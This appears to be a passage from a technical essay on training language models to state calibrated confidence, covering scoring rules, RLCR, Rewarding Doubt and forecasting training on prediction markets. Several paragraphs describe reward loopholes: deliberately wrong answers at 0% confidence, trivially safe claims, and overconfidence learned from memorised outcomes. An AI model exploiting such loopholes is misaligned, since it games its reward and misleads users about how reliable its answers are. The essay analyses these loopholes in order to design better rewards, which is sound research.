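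Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities because its loss is a proper scoring rule, which means the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. For each token, the loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If "B" follows a certain kind of passage 70% of the time, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives "B" a probability of 70%.

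A reward for good answers doesn't have this property. Suppose a pretrained model correctly assigns "B" a probability of 70% and "C" 30%, and a right answer earns 1 point. "B" then earns 0.4 points more than "C" on average. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the reward training formula in the previous section raises the odds of "B" from 2.3 to 1 to about 127 to 1. The model now answers "B" 99% of the time, but "B" is still right only 70% of the time.

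The results of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fit this explanation. The paper defines calibration by how often a model repeats an answer, so an answer given in 70% of runs, in whatever words, should be right about 70% of the time. The pretrained version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Reasoning step by step before answering could make calibration worse, which suggests that preference training isn't the only cause of poor calibration.

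These studies measured token probabilities and agreement between runs, but users see the confidence a model states. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their versions from before that training used more of the scale.

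A model can become more confident without becoming less calibrated if its accuracy rises too. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. They ran three of their six tests both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives six comparisons for each model. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in five of them, while Mistral 7B's rose in five, by at most 0.014. On school mathematics with reasoning, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, partly because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

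Other kinds of further training can also help. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more question sets than it worsened. The GPT-4 result is therefore a reason for caution about one kind of training, not about all further training.

Developers who still have the pretrained version of a model can use it to correct some of the miscalibration that post-training introduces. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to adjust the post-trained model's confidence by comparing the two versions, without retraining either. The paper warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

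### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a student should always guess, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average.

They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

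Most benchmarks that developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 and the first 60, even though the second gave 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh so many tests that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks need different scoring.

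Taking points off for wrong answers helps. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and "I don't know" costs nothing, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 9-point penalty only above 90%. But the model still learns only when to answer. With a 1-point penalty, it should answer whether it is 55% or 99% sure, and the scoring doesn't reward it for stating its confidence.

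A user who asks for a forecast mostly wants to know how likely the event is, and a yes-or-no answer leaves that out. The model answers "no" whether its credence is 4% or 40%. If it also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to keep it accurate.

### A reward that is highest at the true probability

The remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the model states, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model earns

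$$R = -(q-y)^2,$$

which is the Brier score for one question with a minus sign, because training maximises rewards. As with any proper scoring rule, the average is best when the model states the event's true probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

For an event with a 30% chance, the averages are:

| Stated probability | Average reward, squared error | Average reward, absolute error |
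|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10% | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 100% | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The last column uses $-|q-y|$, whose average is highest at 0%. Training with it would teach a model to round every probability to 0% or 100%, even though this formula also penalises larger errors more and looks just as sensible.

A model can't learn to say 30% from one question, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Suppose it gives the same probability $q$ to ten questions because it can't tell them apart, and three of them turn out "yes". In training, each "yes" raises $q$ by an amount proportional to $1-q$, and each "no" lowers it by an amount proportional to $q$. These changes balance when $3(1-q) = 7q$, so $q = 0.3$. But if the model can recognise each question and remember its outcome, it can earn a perfect reward in training by answering 0% or 100%,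 and will be badly overconfident on new questions.

The squared reward also changes little near the right answer. Stating 5% for an event with a 1% chance lowers the expected reward by only $0.04^2$, or 0.0016 points, the same as stating 54% instead of 50%. A logarithmic reward, which for a stated probability $q$ is $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't, is also proper and more sensitive to such errors. With natural logarithms, stating 5% instead of 1% lowers the expected reward by about 0.025 points, roughly eight times as much as stating 54% instead of 50%. This could matter when a model is asked whether unemployment will exceed 10% in 2030, since 1% and 5% are both plausible answers but would justify different precautions.

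### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the squared reward to questions where the model must find the answer as well as state its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is now 1 if the model's answer is right.

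The extra point closes a loophole. With the squared term alone, a model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so earns −0.24 on average, but it could earn a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, a calibrated answer with probability $p$ of being right earns

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

so the 60% answer earns 0.36 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability.

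The logarithmic reward can't simply replace the squared one here, because its penalties have no limit. Even with an extra point for a right answer, the 60% answer would average −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

RLCR doesn't stop a model from choosing an easy claim. If a user asks what AI will do to jobs, a model that answers "Some jobs will change" with 100% confidence earns the maximum reward. Training questions need to specify what the model has to predict, such as the unemployment rate in a given month.

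Damani and colleagues trained a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both in two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. It wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence. They then compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers:

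| HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The pretrained model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, although pretrained models can have well-calibrated token probabilities. The model apparently needs training to express the uncertainty in those probabilities in words.

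The ordinary model must have given a confidence close to 100% almost every time. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error and a Brier score of exactly 0.37.

Part of RLCR's improvement comes from the model learning its overall accuracy, about 62%. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. But the model also learned which of its answers were more likely to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the ordinary model.

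The researchers also tested how much of the gain came from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the ordinary model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore produced most of the gain, and a prompt such as "think carefully about how sure you are" is a poor substitute for it.

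### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loophole by separating answering from stating confidence. The model answers a trivia question, the answer is then fixed, and only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, affects the reward. The paper can therefore use the logarithmic rule, with a cap that keeps the penalty finite when the model is wrong at full confidence.

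For Llama 3 8B, calibration error on the trivia questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 86% of the time, up from 59%. Before training, most confidence ratings were 8 or above.

A separate program that estimated the chance of a right answer from the model's internal states had an even lower calibration error, 0.019. This suggests that training mainly taught the model to report information it already had. The training worked less well on other models, where calibration error fell from above 0.3 to 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B and to 0.13–0.15 for two small Qwen models.

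The scale from 0 to 10 would be too coarse for rare events. A model trained this way could answer 0% or 10%, but not 4%, so it would need finer steps to give a useful probability of mass unemployment.

### Correcting the reward model

Both methods need questions with known answers, but much of a chat model's training uses human preferences. Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models fitted to those preferences give higher scores for stated confidence alone. They had reward models score pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence rating added and the other with a low one. The answer with the high rating consistently scored better, even when people had rejected that answer. Training a chat model on such scores would teach it to sound confident.

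They tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. If $r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

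$$r + 2(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the model states 100% confidence and loses a point if it states 0%. The reverse is true for an answer that scores 1 point below average.

On common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary RLHF, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the changed formula. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, so they had mostly learned to lower their confidence overall.

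Neither correction uses a proper scoring rule. The formula is a straight line in $s$, so the best confidence to state is 100% for an answer that will probably score above average and 0% for any other. The formula may still improve calibration in practice because training ends before the model reaches those extremes. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the two corrections on trivia questions, calibration error was 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the untrained model's 0.346. That comparison favours *Rewarding Doubt*, which trained on the same kind of trivia questions with answer keys, but it shows that the corrections don't work everywhere.

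A more basic problem with forecasts is that raters can't check them yet, so a reward model trained on their choices can only match confidence to how much people like an answer.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) trained a Llama 2 model to write whole paragraphs that included statements of confidence. Another model, standing in for a reader, used each paragraph to estimate the answers to related questions, and the reward was based on how those estimates scored under a proper scoring rule. The estimates were better calibrated than those based on paragraphs from models trained for factual accuracy alone. The method suits questions about jobs because people usually ask for an explanation and not just a number, but it still needs training questions with known answers.

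### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

A model calibrated only on trivia is of little use to someone asking about unemployment. Both main studies tested their models on subjects not covered in training. For RLCR, the "without" results in the table come from ordinary reinforcement learning, and for *Rewarding Doubt* they come from the original chat model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error without | Calibration error with |
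|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (RLCR) | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (RLCR) | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five unfamiliar sets | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Trivia (*Rewarding Doubt*) | Trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 |
| | Medical exam questions | 0.448 | 0.115 |
| | Common-sense questions | 0.282 | 0.293 |

Calibration training usually helped on unfamiliar questions, but large errors remained, and it brought no improvement on the common-sense questions. Damani and colleagues also found that their model's confidence in competing answers to unfamiliar questions often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than the ordinary model's.

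Even these tests are closer to the training questions than a forecast for 2030 would be. The answers to exam and trivia questions already exist, so the model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge or mistakes in its reasoning. A model can learn to detect when its recall of a fact is unreliable. But an unemployment forecast can still be uncertain when the model recalls every published figure perfectly, because employers haven't yet made the decisions that will determine the answer.

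Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy. In the mathematics experiment, a version of RLCR that first learned from examples of good uncertainty analysis had a lower error on unfamiliar sets (0.18), but its accuracy there fell from about 51% to 44%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models in the related skill of producing random outputs with the intended frequencies. Scores on school mathematics problems fell from 0.494 to 0.414 with one version of the training and to 0.321 with another, though several other scores improved.

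Nearly all these experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chat models. Some recent commercial models gave well-calibrated 80% ranges in Vivalt's test on economic experiments, so good calibration is possible in larger models. The developers don't seem to have published which part of the training was responsible.

### Training on settled forecasting questions

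The most direct way to train a forecaster is to reward it for accurate forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions, each with relevant news headlines. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, and was much better calibrated. They estimate from a simulation that the model would have returned more than 10% by betting on Polymarket.

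According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training used over 110,000 settled Polymarket events, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The prompt supplied the information, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to search for it. *FutureWorld* also describes later work by Jeen and colleagues, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 settled yes-or-no questions with a Brier reward. The trained model did notably better on Metaculus questions.

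*FutureWorld* is a training environment in which a model searches for evidence on a question that is still open, gives a forecast, and receives its reward when the outcome is known. This avoids look-ahead leakage, but it delays the reward until the question is settled. A developer could therefore train on questions about the next week many times a year, but on questions that take a year to settle only once.

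Prediction markets also cover only some subjects. A program can instead generate questions from news articles, including open-ended ones where the model must name the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that researchers have trained a model on tens of thousands of such questions, with rewards for both accuracy and the Brier score, and tested its calibration on unfamiliar questions. Nobody has yet tested the model in real-money betting or in tournaments against experts.

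Xu et al. also warn that training on single outcomes can reward bad reasoning. Suppose a model writes several lines of reasoning about whether a company will announce layoffs, and the company does. Training reinforces the reasoning that ended in the highest probability, even if it rested on a rumour that happened to be true. Over enough varied questions, bad reasons should fail as often as they succeed, but with fewer questions, the model may learn to write convincing explanations of what happened instead of weighing what people knew beforehand.

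Look-ahead leakage is a problem in training too. A model with access to the outcomes gets the highest reward by answering 0% or 100%, which does not prepare it for questions about the future.

### Learning from market prices

A developer can reward a model for matching the market price instead of waiting for an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices as the best available substitute for true probabilities in the experiments that don't use outcomes.

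A price is much less noisy than an outcome. If an event has a 10% chance, its outcome of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If prices are typically off by 5 points and their errors are independent, one price is as informative as $(30/5)^2 = 36$ outcomes. The model also gets its reward immediately, without waiting for the outcome.

A model trained only to match market prices also learns the market's mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model will struggle to beat the market and that prices are noisier when few people trade. It recommends training on both prices and outcomes, and giving less weight to thinly traded markets.

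It matters how a developer combines market prices with outcomes. The same paper describes an earlier method that counted a forecast as correct if it lay within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. With a price of 60%, the acceptable range would be 60–75% if the event happened and, by the same rule, 45–60% if it didn't. If the ranges include their endpoints, a forecast of exactly 60% counts as correct either way, so the safest strategy is to copy the price.

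### What could replace the missing outcome for 2030?

Short-term questions, expert forecasts and consistency checks can provide a training reward long before the 2030 outcome is known, but each would introduce its own error.

A model trained on short-term questions may learn ranges that are too narrow for long-term ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment changes at random by about 0.2 percentage points a month. After three months, its standard deviation is $0.2\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$ points, and an 80% range would extend about 0.44 points either side of today's rate. After four years, the standard deviation is $0.2\sqrt{48} \approx 1.4$ points. If the model still gave the three-month range, that range would contain the outcome only 25% of the time.

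A model could learn to widen its ranges by training on questions that settle after one, three, six and twelve months. But that wouldn't prepare it for a structural break, such as AI replacing a large share of a country's workforce. If this had never happened in the training questions, any proper scoring rule would favor forecasts close to 0%, so the model could still be wrong about 2030 even if the reward worked as designed.

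Adding more questions from the same period would help less than adding the same number of independent questions. If each event has a 1% chance, then with a reward based on squared error, it takes about 100 independent questions before stating 1% beats stating 5% by twice the standard error. Unemployment in 100 countries in one year doesn't provide 100 independent questions, because a single recession or advance in AI can affect most of them at once.

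Training on expert forecasts avoids waiting for outcomes but limits what the model can learn. If the reward is $-(q-e)^2$, where $q$ is the model's probability and $e$ is an expert's, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the average of the experts' answers. A training set divided equally between experts who say 1% and experts who say 10% would teach the model to say 5.5%, which no expert in the set believes. The developer's choice of experts would determine the forecast. After this training, the model's agreement with economists would also no longer be evidence of its own judgement.

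Consistency checks don't require known outcomes or experts, but a model could earn the full reward by forecasting either a 2% or an 80% chance of mass unemployment, as long as its conditional forecasts were consistent with that number. When two of its answers conflict, the model could also learn to make them agree by changing the more accurate one.

Combining these methods might work better than using any one alone. Training on outcomes could teach the model how much employment usually changes in a year, expert forecasts could keep its long-term answers within a plausible range, and consistency checks could make its short-term and long-term answers compatible. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each method, and couldn't yet check that decision against 2030 outcomes.

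Researchers could use older models to partly test whether training on short-term questions improves calibration on long-term ones. They could take a model whose training data ended in late 2023, train it only on questions that settled within a few months, and ask it to forecast employment and unemployment through late 2026. The outcomes are now known, but the model couldn't have read them. Comparing its calibration at three months, one year and three years would show how quickly the benefit of the training fades as forecasts look further ahead. The test would cover only one three-year period, in which US unemployment never came near 10%. It could therefore show whether the model's ranges are too narrow or too wide, but not whether it assigns the right probability to mass unemployment.
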